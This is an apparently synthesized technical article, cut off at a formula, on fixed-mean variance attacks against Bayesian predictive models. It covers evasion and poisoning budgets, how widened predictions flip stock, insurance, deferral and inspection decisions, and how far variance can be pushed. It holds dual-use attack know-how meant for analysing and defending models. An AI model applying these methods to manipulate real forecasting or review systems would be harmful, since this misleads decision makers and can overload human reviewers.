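# Attacks that widen a Bayesian model's predictions without moving their mean

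## What a Bayesian prediction contains and what the attack changes

A Bayesian model returns a probability distribution for the quantity it predicts, rather than a single number. For tomorrow's electricity demand in a city, it gives a range of values and a probability for each part of the range. The mean of the distribution serves as the forecast. The width shows how far the outcome may fall from the forecast, and many decisions depend on it, such as how much stock to hold, how large a reserve to keep, and whether to pass a case to a person. A *fixed-mean variance attack* multiplies the distribution's variance (its squared spread) by a chosen factor without moving the mean, so anyone who monitors only the mean will not notice it.

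### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

Bayesian inference starts from a *prior distribution*, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of a model's unknown parameters before any data come in. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the data given that value, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This gives the *posterior distribution* over the parameters. A user usually wants to know about the next case, so the model makes a prediction under every possible parameter value and averages these predictions, weighting each by the posterior probability of that value. The average is the *posterior predictive distribution*, or *predictive distribution*. The predictive mean is the centre of this distribution, and the predictive variance measures its spread.

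In linear regression with known noise, all of this has an exact formula. The model is

y = x'β + noise.

Here y is the outcome and x is a column of input values, such as the floor area and age of a house. β is a column of unknown coefficients, one per input. The prime turns a column into a row, so x'β multiplies each input by its coefficient and adds the products. The noise is normal with mean zero and variance σ², which the modeller knows in advance. The prior for β is normal with mean μ₀ and precision matrix Λ₀. A precision matrix is the inverse of a covariance matrix, so high precision means little uncertainty.

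Now let X be the table of training inputs, one record per row, and Y the column of training outcomes. The posterior for β is again normal, with precision Λ and mean μ:

Λ = Λ₀ + X'X/σ²

μ = Λ⁻¹(Λ₀μ₀ + X'Y/σ²)

Every record adds something to Λ, and the posterior narrows as records accumulate. The mean μ is a compromise between the prior guess and the data. For a new input x, the predictive distribution is normal too:

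predictive mean = x'μ

predictive variance = σ² + x'Λ⁻¹x

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) uses these formulas. Its main text calls Λ a covariance matrix, but the formula in its supplement shows that Λ is the precision matrix. The University of Edinburgh's course notes, *Bayesian inference and prediction*, derive the same two formulas without solving an integral. Since β is normal, the weighted sum x'β is also normal, with mean x'μ and variance x'Λ⁻¹x. The independent noise has mean zero and variance σ², so it adds σ² to the variance without changing the mean.

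### Epistemic variance and noise variance

The predictive variance has two terms because uncertainty about the next outcome has two sources. The law of total variance separates them for any model with finite variance, not just for linear regression:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | β)] + Var(E[y | β]).

The outer average and the outer variance are both taken over the posterior for β. The first term is the *noise variance*, also called aleatoric variance. It is the spread that would remain if β were known, averaged over the posterior. In the regression above, it is σ² for every β. The second term is the *epistemic variance*, which measures how much the mean prediction varies across plausible values of β. Here it is x'Λ⁻¹x, and more data would reduce it.

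An invented example shows how differently the epistemic variance and the noise variance behave. Suppose there is one input, the noise variance σ² is 1, the prior precision is 1, and the model has learned from nine records whose inputs were all 1 or −1. Then Λ is 10. At x = 1, within the range of the training inputs, the epistemic variance is 0.1 and the predictive variance is 1.1. At x = 5, far outside that range, the epistemic variance is 25/10 = 2.5 and the predictive variance is 3.5. With ninety such records, Λ rises to 91 and the epistemic variance at x = 5 drops to about 0.27, while the noise variance is still 1.

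Most models in use have no such formula. A Bayesian neural network, for instance, puts a probability distribution on the network's weights, and nobody can write its posterior down exactly. Practitioners instead draw samples from the posterior, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), or fit a simpler distribution to it (variational inference). The variance still splits into the same two terms, but they have to estimate both from samples.

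### The same mean with four times the variance

Suppose a forecast's predictive distribution is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Its variance is 100, and its 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the mean, runs from 80.4 to 119.6. The attacker wants the model to return a *target distribution* instead, in this case a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Its variance is 400, four times the original, and its 95% interval runs from 60.8 to 139.2. Someone who records only the point forecast would see no change, because the mean is still 100.

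The attack widens the prediction without making the real outcome any harder to predict. The model computes the correct width for the altered input or training set, so a test of the software would find no error in the calculation.

The Edinburgh notes show that the predictive mean is the best single guess under squared-error loss, so a team that scores its model this way can ignore the width of the predictions without getting a worse score. The notes add that uncertain predictions can still prompt someone to step in or collect more data. An attacker can target these uses by widening the predictions.

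An attack counts as fixed-mean only if the mean barely moves. If the variance quadruples while the mean drifts from 100 to 115, the experiment has exposed a weakness in the model, but a monitor on the mean might detect the attack. Published experiments include some where the mean shifts and some where it stays fixed, and only the latter are direct evidence about fixed-mean attacks.

### Evasion and poisoning

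An attacker can interfere in two places. An *evasion attack* changes the input of a trained model. Arce and colleagues imagine a winery that knows the true chemical indicators of its wine but declares slightly different ones to a rating agency. In the formulas, μ and Λ stay the same and x becomes x*. Because x appears in both the mean and the variance, a careless change moves both. The attacker needs a change that raises x'Λ⁻¹x and holds x'μ constant. The input does not affect σ², so in the example all of the extra 300 must come from the epistemic variance.

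A *poisoning attack* changes the data from which the model learns, so the attacker moves μ and Λ while the input x stays genuine. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study an attacker who may only delete true records or add copies of them, so that no record contains a false value. An evasion attack alters one case at a time, whereas a poisoned posterior affects every later prediction. If the modeller estimates the noise variance σ² from the data, poisoning can inflate that too.

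Without some limit the exercise would be trivial, since an attacker could submit an absurd input or delete the whole training set. The *attack budget* sets the largest change allowed. For evasion it is a distance ε, and the altered input must satisfy

‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

Arce and colleagues mostly use Euclidean distance to limit how far the attacker can move the inputs. How much change a given limit ε allows depends on the scale of the inputs. In their basic simulation each input has a standard deviation of 1, so ε = 1 lets the attacker shift one input by one standard deviation, or several inputs by smaller amounts.

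For poisoning the budget is a number B of deletions and extra copies. Carreau and colleagues give each record i a weight wᵢ, where 0 deletes the record, 1 keeps it and 3 leaves three copies in the data. The weights must satisfy

Σ|wᵢ − 1| ≤ B,

with a separate cap L on the weight of any one record. Deleting two records and leaving three copies of another therefore spends four units: one for each deletion and two for the extra copies. Four units are a lot in a data set of fifty records and next to nothing in one of a million. In both kinds of attack the budget stands in for the wish to escape notice. It does not measure the chance of detection, which depends on the checks the defender runs.

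A *white-box* attacker knows the model completely. For evasion, Arce and colleagues assume full knowledge of the model, its prior and its posterior. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) assumes that the poisoner knows the data, the prior and the likelihood (the rule that gives the probability of the data for each parameter value). For attacks meant to change a decision, it assumes that the poisoner also knows how the decision maker values the possible results.

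A *gray-box* attacker knows only part of this. Arce and colleagues test several such attackers, including one with a third of the training data and one who knows seven of the eleven inputs. Most work on Bayesian models assumes a white box, which is a sensible starting point for studying the worst case. If the best possible white-box attack fails within a given budget, a less informed attacker with the same budget will fail too. But a white-box attack that succeeds may not work for an outsider, who may never obtain the knowledge it requires.

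### Where the idea came from

Research on such manipulation is called adversarial machine learning, and for most of its history it has focused on causing wrong answers. A typical attack changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier name the wrong object. Regression has received less attention, probably because, as Arce and colleagues suggest, it has no boundary between right and wrong labels by which to score an attack. Researchers who attacked Bayesian models mostly used standard methods that target the mean prediction.

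Attacks on the width itself came later. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) damaged the confidence scores of image classifiers without changing the predicted labels. Arce and colleagues then attacked regression models with the explicit goal of keeping the mean the same and quadrupling the variance.

Poisoning attacks grew out of older diagnostic methods. Carreau and colleagues point to Cook, who in 1977 deleted records from regressions to find outliers, and to Johnson and Geisser, who in 1983 measured how particular records affect a Bayesian predictive distribution. Carreau and colleagues turned this kind of diagnosis into an attack that pulls the whole posterior towards a target. Naveiro and colleagues let the attacker specify just a few features of the posterior instead of a whole target, which suits someone who cares about only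 one mean and one variance.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found errors in the public code behind four papers that had reported Bayesian neural networks to be robust to attack. The code for all four applied the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, twice. In two of the papers, numerical overflow had also set many gradients to zero, which left gradient-based attacks without a direction to follow and made the network look safe. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC, had a published accuracy of 97.0% under a 40-step gradient attack. Feng and colleagues measured 2.19% after correcting the errors. For a variational method, the accuracy fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. Earlier hopes of robustness had also rested on the argument that an altered input should look unfamiliar and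 so raise the epistemic variance, which would reveal the attack, and on a theoretical result that the gradients guiding an attack vanish for a Bayesian neural network with unlimited data. Feng and colleagues do not dispute that theoretical result, only the experiments that seemed to support it.

These experiments concern the labels that classifiers assign, so they are no evidence that anyone can widen a regression forecast and keep its mean. They do remove a reason for assuming that a model is safe because it is Bayesian. The first of the two hopes, that an altered input would raise the epistemic variance, would have offered little protection here even if it had held. A rise in variance may warn a defender who fears a wrong answer, but it is the goal of a fixed-mean variance attack.

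## Which decisions change when only the variance changes

Widening a predictive distribution without moving its mean changes expected utility only if utility is curved or has a threshold. Utility scores how good each outcome is, and a Bayesian decision maker takes the action with the highest average utility over the predictive distribution. If utility is a straight-line function of the outcome, that average depends only on the mean. For example, a seller who earns 3 euros per unit and faces mean demand of 100 units expects to earn 300 euros whether the standard deviation is 10 or 20.

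### The curvature test

Let g(y) be the utility of outcome y, m the predictive mean and v the predictive variance. Close to m, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates any smooth g:

g(y) ≈ g(m) + g'(m)(y − m) + ½g''(m)(y − m)².

Now average both sides over the predictive distribution. The middle term vanishes, because y − m averages zero, and the average of (y − m)² is v by definition. What remains is

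E[g(y)] ≈ g(m) + ½g''(m)v.

If the attacker multiplies v by four, expected utility changes by about 1.5 × g''(m) × v, so it falls if the utility function is concave (bends downwards) and rises if it is convex. Arce and colleagues give a convex example in which a winery's utility is the market value of a bottle of quality y, exp(y²/100), minus a production cost that does not depend on y. With an invented predictive mean of 6 and a variance of 0.5, the expected value before costs is 1.446. Raising the variance to 2 increases it by 2.7%, to 1.485.

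The approximation is exact for quadratic utility and good when g bends little over the width of the distribution. It fails when the utility has a threshold, so the expected utility must then be calculated directly. If the utility is 1 above 120 and 0 below, g'' is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, yet the expected utility is the probability of exceeding 120, which depends on the width.

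Curvature in the utility is also not enough to change a choice. Under squared error, the expected loss from reporting a number a is

E[(y − a)²] = v + (m − a)².

In the running example, the loss at the best report rises from 100 to 400, but the best report is still the mean because the variance v adds the same amount to the loss of every report. If the difference in utility between two actions is a straight-line function of y, no fixed-mean attack can reverse the choice between them. Naveiro and colleagues build their decision attacks on the same difference. The best action depends on the posterior only through expected utilities, so their attacker changes the sign of the difference between two actions' expected utilities, as in their radon example. An attacker who knows this much has no particular reason to keep the mean fixed unless someone is monitoring it.

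### Mean-preserving spreads

Economists settled much of this for risk in general. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, asked when one random quantity is riskier than another with the same mean, and compared four answers:

- It equals the other quantity plus noise that averages zero whatever value the other takes.
- Every risk averter, meaning anyone with concave utility, prefers the other.
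- It has more probability in the tails, after someone moves probability out of the centre in a way that keeps the mean.
- It has the larger variance.

They called the single shift of probability from the centre to the tails a *mean-preserving spread*, and proved that the first three answers agree if one allows a sequence of such shifts. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997), in *Increasing risk .1. A definition*, found an error in one step of the proof and fixed it without changing any conclusion.

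The running example passes all four tests. A normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20 is the original distribution plus independent normal noise with variance 300, so everyone with concave utility is worse off. Rothschild and Stiglitz's proofs cover outcomes in a bounded interval, and a normal distribution is unbounded, but showing that the noise makes these people worse off needs only Jensen's inequality (the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average).

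A larger variance alone does not guarantee any of this, which matters to analysts who work with skewed predictions. Suppose forecast A gives 70 with probability 0.1 and 103.3 with probability 0.9, while forecast B gives 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2. Both have mean 100, but A has a variance of 100 and B has 400, the same fourfold increase as in the running example. A firm that loses one euro for each unit below 90 and gains nothing from units above it has a concave utility. It still prefers B, because A costs it 2 euros on average and B never falls below 90.

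Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that ranking by variance agrees with ranking by expected utility for all distributions only if the utility is quadratic. The two rankings also agree when the distributions differ only in location and scale, as two normals do. Rothschild and Stiglitz also showed that when a smooth utility is concave in some places and convex in others, one spread can raise expected utility and a further spread can lower it. So someone who stress-tests a skewed prediction has to run the new distribution through the actual decision rule instead of relying on the variance ratio.

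### The running example under six rules

The figures here are calculated from two normal distributions with mean 100 and standard deviations of 10 and 20, not taken from experiments.

Suppose a model forecasts demand on a local power line that can carry 120. The attack raises the chance of exceeding that limit from 2.3% to 15.9%. An operator who rejects new connections when the chance is above 5% will now reject them. This benefits an applicant's rivals and anyone who wants its project delayed.

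**Ordering stock.** A shop that loses 19 times as much from a missing unit as from an unsold one minimises its expected cost by ordering the 95% quantile of predicted demand. When the attack widens the prediction, the shop's order rises from 116 units to 133. Real demand is no more variable than before, so nearly all the extra units go unsold, and expected leftover stock rises from about 17 units to about 33. The supplier benefits from the larger order, as does a competitor that wants the shop's cash tied up in stock.

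**Accepting a sure amount.** Exponential utility, −exp(−ay), describes a decision maker with constant risk aversion a. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that is exactly as good as the gamble, and for a normal distribution it is

m − av/2.

With a = 0.1, the gamble's certainty equivalent falls from 95 to 80. The owner would have refused a sure 90 before the attack but now accepts it, so a buyer who offers 90 gets something worth 100 on average. The owner would also pay up to 20 instead of 5 for a policy that guaranteed 100, which would benefit an insurer or a broker on commission. The Taylor approximation is poor at the higher variance, giving a certainty equivalent of 89 instead of 80, because exponential utility curves a lot over a distribution this wide.

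In Bayesian optimisation, a model picks which setting of a process to try next, such as the temperature of a reactor. Many such systems choose the setting with the highest score, calculated as the predictive mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, because an uncertain setting might turn out very good. With a multiple of two, an attack that adds 10 to a setting's standard deviation raises its score from 120 to 140, putting it ahead of a rival at 125. This would benefit a vendor who wants its own material tested first, or a competitor who wants the laboratory to waste a trial.

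**Dividing money between a risky and a safe asset.** A mean-variance investor chooses the number of units w to maximise w(m − c) − ½kw²v, where c is the sure return given up per unit and k measures risk aversion. The best holding is

w = (m − c)/(kv),

and it drops to a quarter when v quadruples, whatever the values of c and k. With c = 95 and k = 0.01, the holding goes from 5 units to 1.25. Sellers of competing assets gain, as does anyone who hopes to buy the same asset while demand is low.

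Widening a model's predictions can make a system defer to a person. If the system sends a case to a reviewer when its 95% interval is wider than 50, an attack that widens the interval from 39 to 78 triggers a review. An applicant may want this because they expect a person to be more lenient than the model. Other attackers may want to delay a case or overwhelm the reviewers with deferrals. The attacker can also be the institution that runs the model, if it wants a pretext for refusing service.

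More variance does not always make decisions more cautious. Suppose a factory's forecast emissions are normally distributed with a mean of 100, and an attack raises the standard deviation from 10 to 20. The legal limit is 80, and inspectors issue a fine only if they are at least 95% sure that the factory exceeded it. The attack lowers the chance of exceeding 80 from 97.7% to 84.1%, so the factory escapes the fine. But a rule that requires less proof, such as shutting the plant when the chance of exceeding 120 is above 5%, would now shut it. More variance can also reduce stock orders. If a shop has the same forecast for demand, and unsold goods cost it so much that its best order is the 30% quantile, it would cut its order from 95 to 90.

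When predictions are normally distributed, widening them moves the probability of exceeding any fixed limit towards one half but never past it. A fixed-mean attack therefore can't change the decisions of a rule that acts on whatever is more likely than not, but it can change those of a rule that requires 95% or 99% confidence.

An attacker who knows the rule seldom needs the full factor of four:

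| Rule | Standard deviation at which the choice flips | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the chance of exceeding 120 is above 5% | 12.2 | 1.48 |
| Fine if the chance of exceeding 80 is at least 95% | 12.2 | 1.48 |
| Test the setting with the highest mean plus two standard deviations (rival at 125) | 12.5 | 1.56 |
| Defer if the 95% interval is wider than 50 | 12.8 | 1.63 |
| Take a sure 90 if it beats the gamble (risk aversion 0.1) | 14.1 | 2.00 |

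Showing that an attacker cannot quadruple the variance therefore does not show that these decisions are safe. The relevant test is whether an attacker can increase the variance enough to change the decision under the organisation's own rule. The increase required depends on how close the ordinary case is to that rule's limit.

### Attacks on systems that choose what to sample

The harms to the power-line applicant, the shop, the owner of the gamble and the investor are inferences from the formulas, as is the factory's escape from its fine. Researchers have attacked sampling rules and systems that hand cases over, but the attacks in the studies below did not widen a regression forecast while keeping its mean fixed.

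The most direct evidence comes from active learning, where a model chooses which examples people label next, usually those it is least certain about. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers that choose this way. Their attacker controls 0.5% of the incoming images and adds a faint wave pattern to each. Over up to 15 rounds, the attacker then adds noise, blurs the images or changes their brightness, and keeps the versions on which the model is most uncertain. People still label these images correctly. The attacker wants the pattern to act as a backdoor, so that once the model has trained on enough of these images, adding the pattern to other images makes the model assign them to the attacker's chosen class.

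On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one model selected images by entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the classes. It picked 29.1% of the attacker's images without the extra rounds and 89.4% after 15 of them. Random selection picked between 7.6% and 10%, about as expected with a labelling budget of 10%. The backdoor then worked on 43.7% of test images with the pattern, up from 29.7%. These results show that raising a model's uncertainty about chosen inputs can determine what it learns from next.

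The attack required white-box access to the model, however. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the images against one model and used them on another with a different architecture or random initialization, the selection rate fell to that of random choice. That is, two networks of similar accuracy were uncertain about different images. Bayesian linear regression may protect the defender less. Its epistemic variance depends only on the training inputs, the prior and the noise variance, so an outsider with similar data could compute nearly the same values. The classifier experiments cannot confirm or refute this conjecture.

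An older experiment suggests that the damage may be temporary. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) tested an uncertainty-sampling classifier on samples that an attacker had designed for it, and the classifier selected them in every round. On synthetic data, the samples reduced accuracy for the first 15 queries, but in effect they only delayed the classifier in finding a good boundary between the classes. The attack did more harm on a digit-recognition task. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review, describes an attack of this kind and adds the condition that the person labelling the samples must mislabel some of them. If the labels are correct, the attacker mostly wastes the labelling budget.

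The best-developed attack on Bayesian optimisation changes the mean. *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits* (Han and Scarlett, 2021) studies systems that use a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of an unknown function, and choose each test by the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The attacker falsifies the measured results, within a limit on the total falsification. It lowers readings outside a target region until the best point appears to lie inside, and leaves readings inside the region unchanged. Han and Scarlett proved that, for sufficiently smooth functions, this can force almost all later tests into the target region even when the limit is far smaller than the number of tests. Their experiments included attackers who did not know the true function.

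Falsified results cannot widen the predictions directly. *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* gives the standard formulas, which that 2024 paper uses for a different purpose. After T tests with results y_T, and with a prior mean of zero,

predictive mean at x = k_T(x)'K_T⁻¹y_T

epistemic variance at x = k(x, x) − k_T(x)'K_T⁻¹k_T(x).

The kernel k gives the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. k_T(x) lists the covariances between x and the inputs already tested, and K_T contains those among the tested inputs, including any measurement noise. The results y_T appear only in the mean. If the kernel and the tested inputs stay the same, a false reading changes the mean but not the variance, the reverse of an attack that changes only the variance. False readings can still affect later variances by changing where the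 system tests next or, if the system re-estimates the kernel from the data, by changing the kernel.

To widen a prediction directly, an attacker has to interfere with where the tests take place or which of them stay in the record. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) assumes an adversary who shifts each chosen input by a limited amount before the measurement. Repeated shifts could keep the model uncertain about the intended inputs. But the paper's two algorithms are for choosing inputs well despite the shifts, and an attack that inflates the variance at a fixed mean would need separate work. Such an attack would also have to be repeated, because a single test without interference at the affected input lowers the variance there. Each success therefore wastes only one trial.

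### Attacks on deferral and human review

In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked systems in which a trained router assigns each case either to a model or to one of several experts. Small changes to the input sent cases to the wrong expert, or to one the attacker chose. They also describe a financial motive: if a specialist is paid per case, an attacker who has a deal with that specialist can profit from every case the router sends there. The attack worked on existing systems, but it targeted the router's scores, which need not depend on predictive variance. For a rule such as "defer if the interval is wider than 50", the study is therefore only evidence of a motive and of a general weakness in automatic hand-overs.

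*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies a case closer to the overloaded review desk. Its classifiers use a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to the input could alter the label. When the proof fails, the classifier abstains and a fallback, often a person, takes over. The attacker adds images with a small white square and random labels to the training data, equal in number to 1% of the genuine images. In one test on handwritten digits, the certifier certified 88.3% of images with the square when the training data were clean, and 15.6% after the poisoning. For images without the square, the rate fell only from 87.5% to 86.6%, so a routine evaluation would not have revealed the attack.

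Accuracy on the marked images also fell, from 98.2% to 29.3% under the same training method, so the centre of the predictions moved along with the confidence. Lorenz and colleagues did not need to prevent this, because the defender in their scenario never sees a marked image before the attack.

What the abstentions cost depends on the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues write the average cost per case as

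c_total = c_model + a × c_fallback,

where a is the share of cases on which the model abstains. A person takes at least seconds for a classification that a machine does in milliseconds, so even a small rise in a can dominate the total. They describe an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertain ones to manual review. An attacker plants the trigger in a widely used software library, reviewers run out of time, and honest developers cannot release their updates. In a second scenario, a sticker on a traffic sign forces the driver of a self-driving car to take over.

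The experiments measured failed proofs but not queues, and the blocked app store and the driver's takeover are only scenarios in this work. Simple arithmetic makes the blocked app store plausible. If a desk can review 40 cases a day and normally receives 20 out of 1,000, an attacker who widens the predictions for another 30 each day makes the backlog grow by 10 cases a day, even though 95% of cases still go through automatically. Whether an attacker can do this to a Bayesian forecast depends on how many cases they can alter and how far each variance will move.

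## How far the variance can be moved while the mean stays put

For Bayesian linear regression with known noise, we can calculate exactly how far an altered input can widen a single prediction. Quadrupling the variance usually requires a very unusual input, unless the training set is small or its features are strongly correlated. Other kinds of model have different limits. The worked figures below come from the formulas, not from experiments.

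### Shifts that leave the mean alone

Let r be the shift x* − x. It changes the predictive mean from x'μ to x'μ + r'μ, so the mean stays the same exactly when

r'μ = 0.

The shift r must be perpendicular to μ. If there is only one feature and its coefficient in μ is not zero, the attacker cannot shift it without moving the mean. With two features, the attacker can move along one line, and with p features, there are p − 1 independent directions. Here p includes only the features that the attacker can alter. The textbook chapter *Regression* treats an intercept as an extra input whose value is always one, so the intercept is not included. A winery that can misdeclare three of its eleven indicators has two independent directions, and one that can misdeclare all eleven has ten.

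With a single input, an attacker has some room to change the variance if the model is curved. *Regression* describes models that apply fixed functions such as x and x² to the input and remain linear in the coefficients. A mean that follows a parabola has the same value at two points, one on each side of the peak, so an attacker can move the input from one to the other without changing the mean.

Some perpendicular directions raise the variance more than others. The attacker's problem is to maximise

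(x + r)'Λ⁻¹(x + r), subject to r'μ = 0 and ‖r‖ ≤ ε.

The best shift always uses the whole budget, because the quantity is convex in r. Let P = I − μμ'/(μ'μ), the matrix that removes from any vector the part pointing along μ. With a very small budget the best shift points along PΛ⁻¹x, the permitted direction in which the variance rises fastest from the starting point. With a very large one it approaches the permitted direction in which the coefficients are most uncertain, which is the leading eigenvector of PΛ⁻¹P. Between these extremes, and leaving aside some special cases, the best shift is

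r = (sI − PΛ⁻¹P)⁻¹PΛ⁻¹x,

where s is larger than every eigenvalue of PΛ⁻¹P and gives r the length ε.

This formula comes from a classical problem in numerical algebra. Zhou, Bai and Li (2019), in *Linear Constrained Rayleigh Quotient Optimization*, minimise a quadratic form over vectors of fixed length that satisfy linear equations. They project the problem onto the permitted directions and prove that the candidate solution with the smallest Lagrange multiplier is the true minimum. Reversing the sign of the quadratic form turns this minimum into the attacker's maximum, so an analyst can compute that maximum exactly for any given input. Arce and colleagues instead minimise the KL divergence from a target distribution. Their problem is generally not convex, so a numerical search may stop at a local minimum.

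### How much epistemic variance the attack needs

Let v₀ be the epistemic variance at the genuine input and v₁ the epistemic variance at the altered one. Multiplying the predictive variance by k means that σ² + v₁ = k(σ² + v₀), or

v₁ = (k − 1)σ² + kv₀.

To quadruple the predictive variance, an attack has to raise the epistemic variance from v₀ to 3σ² + 4v₀, where σ² is the noise variance. If v₀ is 1% of σ², as it can easily be in a model with plenty of data, the epistemic variance has to become 304 times as large.

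### Two worked cases

Take independent features with a standard normal distribution, a noise variance of 1 and a standard normal prior for each coefficient. On average, each training record then adds the identity matrix I to the precision matrix, so Λ ≈ (n + 1)I after n records. The epistemic variance is about ‖x‖²/(n + 1) and depends only on the distance from the origin, which is the average input. The condition for a k-fold variance becomes

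‖x*‖² = (k − 1)(n + 1) + k‖x‖².

The basic simulation of Arce and colleagues fits this description, with 700 training records and two features whose true coefficients are −1 and 2. To quadruple the variance, an attacker needs an input about 46 units from the origin (one unit is one standard deviation of a feature). The mean is much easier to move. Moving the input one unit along μ changes the forecast by about 2.2, which is more than two standard deviations of the noise. Moving a typical input one unit perpendicular to μ raises the variance by less than 1%.

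With only ten records, an attacker who starts at (0.43, 0.33) needs an input 5.85 units from the origin, which is a shift of 5.3 units if the mean stays fixed. A shift of one unit multiplies the variance by 1.18, a shift of two units multiplies it by 1.54, and a shift of 2.9 units doubles it.

Keeping the mean fixed barely limits this attacker, since even without that constraint, a two-unit shift in the best direction would multiply the variance by only 1.55. The starting input is nearly at right angles to μ, so moving it straight away from the origin hardly changes the predicted mean. For an input equally far from the origin but lying along μ, the constraint would lower the factor from 1.55 to 1.35.

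A factor of 1.54 is enough to change some decisions, since the power-line operator and the emissions inspectors in the earlier examples change theirs at 1.48. The altered input would not look strange either, because about 4% of genuine inputs lie at least as far from the origin. Only about one in 26 million genuine inputs lies as far out as the fourfold attack requires, so a leverage check is much more likely to catch that attack.

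The required distance grows with the square root of the number of records. For an attacker who starts at the average input:

| Training records | Distance for 1.5 times the variance | Distance for 4 times the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 17.4 |
| 700 | 18.7 | 45.9 |
| 10,000 | 70.7 | 173.2 |

The approximation for Λ is good at 700 records and rough at ten. Ten random records can easily leave a precision of 6.5 in one direction and 15.5 in another. The distance needed to quadruple the variance would then be anywhere from 4.4 to 6.8 units, depending on which direction keeps the predicted mean fixed for the given μ. An analyst with a small training set should use the actual Λ.

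### An attacker who has to estimate μ

The calculations so far assume a white-box attacker. An outsider with similar training inputs could compute nearly the right epistemic variance, but μ also depends on the outcomes. Without μ, the outsider does not know which shifts are perpendicular to it.

Suppose the outsider collects n records from the same source as the defender and uses the same prior. With a noise variance of 1, the two estimates of μ typically differ by about √(2/n) in any given direction. A fourfold variance needs a shift of about √(3n). The defender's forecast therefore drifts by about

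√(2/n) × √(3n) = √6 ≈ 2.4

standard deviations of the noise. More data do not help the outsider if the defender has more too, because the required shift grows as fast as the estimates improve. Even an outsider who knew the true coefficients would cause a drift of about 1.7, since the defender's own estimate contains error. With a drift this large, the attack no longer counts as fixed-mean. If the goal is only 1.5 times the variance, the drift with equal data sets is about one standard deviation.

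An attack on the variance moves the input in a direction where the training data provide little information about the coefficients. An outsider with similar data is uncertain about μ in the same direction, so keeping the outcomes and fitted coefficients secret protects more against a fixed-mean attack than against one that may move the mean.

### Correlated features

When features are correlated, a much smaller change to the input can be enough. If two features nearly always rise and fall together, as a house's floor area and number of rooms do, the model can estimate their combined effect precisely from the records but their separate effects only poorly. The predictive variance therefore grows quickly when one feature rises while the other falls.

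With 700 records again and two standard normal features whose correlation is 0.99, the precision in the direction where the features move apart is only about 8, compared with 701 for independent features. Starting from the average input, an attacker can quadruple the variance with a shift of 4.9 units in that direction instead of 46. A shift of two units multiplies the variance by 1.5. Each feature is then 1.4 standard deviations from its average, so the input would pass a check on each feature separately, even though the gap between the features is 20 times its usual standard deviation.

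Whether a fixed-mean attacker can use this weakness depends on μ:

- If the two coefficients are equal, opposite changes in the features cancel out in the forecast. The attacker can use the weak direction fully and needs 4.9 units.
- If μ is proportional to (−1, 2), the attacker must move along (2, 1), where both features rise. This is closer to the usual pattern in the data, and the distance is 15 units.
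- If the coefficients are equal in size and opposite in sign, the weak direction is the one that moves the mean most. The permitted direction follows the data exactly, and the attacker needs 65 units, more than with independent features.

High correlation is therefore a reason to compute the ceiling, but it does not by itself show that a model is exposed. Models with many features deserve particular attention because they have more perpendicular directions, one of which may coincide with a weak direction in the data.

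The scale of the features also matters. Arce and colleagues give an example with two correlated features, whose variances are 10 and 20 and whose covariance is 14 (a correlation of 0.99). They start from (0.35, 0.35) and allow a shift of two units. With 700 training records, the shift can raise the predictive variance by at most about 5%, or about 1% if the mean has to stay fixed. In their test, the mean moved. The limits are low because widely spread features make each record more informative, even in the weak direction, and because two units are less than one standard deviation of either feature.

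### Unknown noise variance

In practice the modeller rarely knows σ² and has to learn it from the data. A standard choice, which Arce and colleagues use for their three real data sets, is the normal-inverse-gamma prior. It gives σ² an inverse-gamma distribution and makes the prior covariance of the coefficients proportional to σ². The predictive distribution is then a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one. Its mean is still x'μ, so the perpendicular-shift condition does not change. Its variance is

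[b/(a − 1)] × (1 + x'Λ⁻¹x),

where a and b are the posterior parameters for σ² and Λ is now Λ₀ + X'X, without the division by σ². The variance is finite only if a is greater than 1.

The factor b/(a − 1) is the posterior mean of σ². It does not depend on the input, so it cancels when an analyst compares the variance before and after the attack. With q = x'Λ⁻¹x, the condition for a k-fold variance is

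q₁ = (k − 1) + kq₀.

This is the earlier condition with σ² set to 1, so uncertainty about the noise widens every prediction but doesn't make it easier for an attacker to multiply the width. Altering the input also leaves the degrees of freedom, 2a, unchanged, so quadrupling the variance doubles the width of every central interval, as it does for a normal distribution. But the probability of crossing a fixed limit depends on the Student-t distribution's heavier tails, so an analyst with few records should calculate it from that distribution.

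### Gaussian processes

In linear regression the variance has no upper limit except the one that the budget imposes. As *Regression* points out, the uncertainty grows with the size of the input. Many Gaussian processes do have a limit, because the data can only subtract from the prior variance. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, note that for stationary kernels, whose covariances depend only on the separation between inputs, the prior variance is the same everywhere. Call it σ_p². No input can then multiply the predictive variance by more than

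(σ² + σ_p²)/(σ² + v₀).

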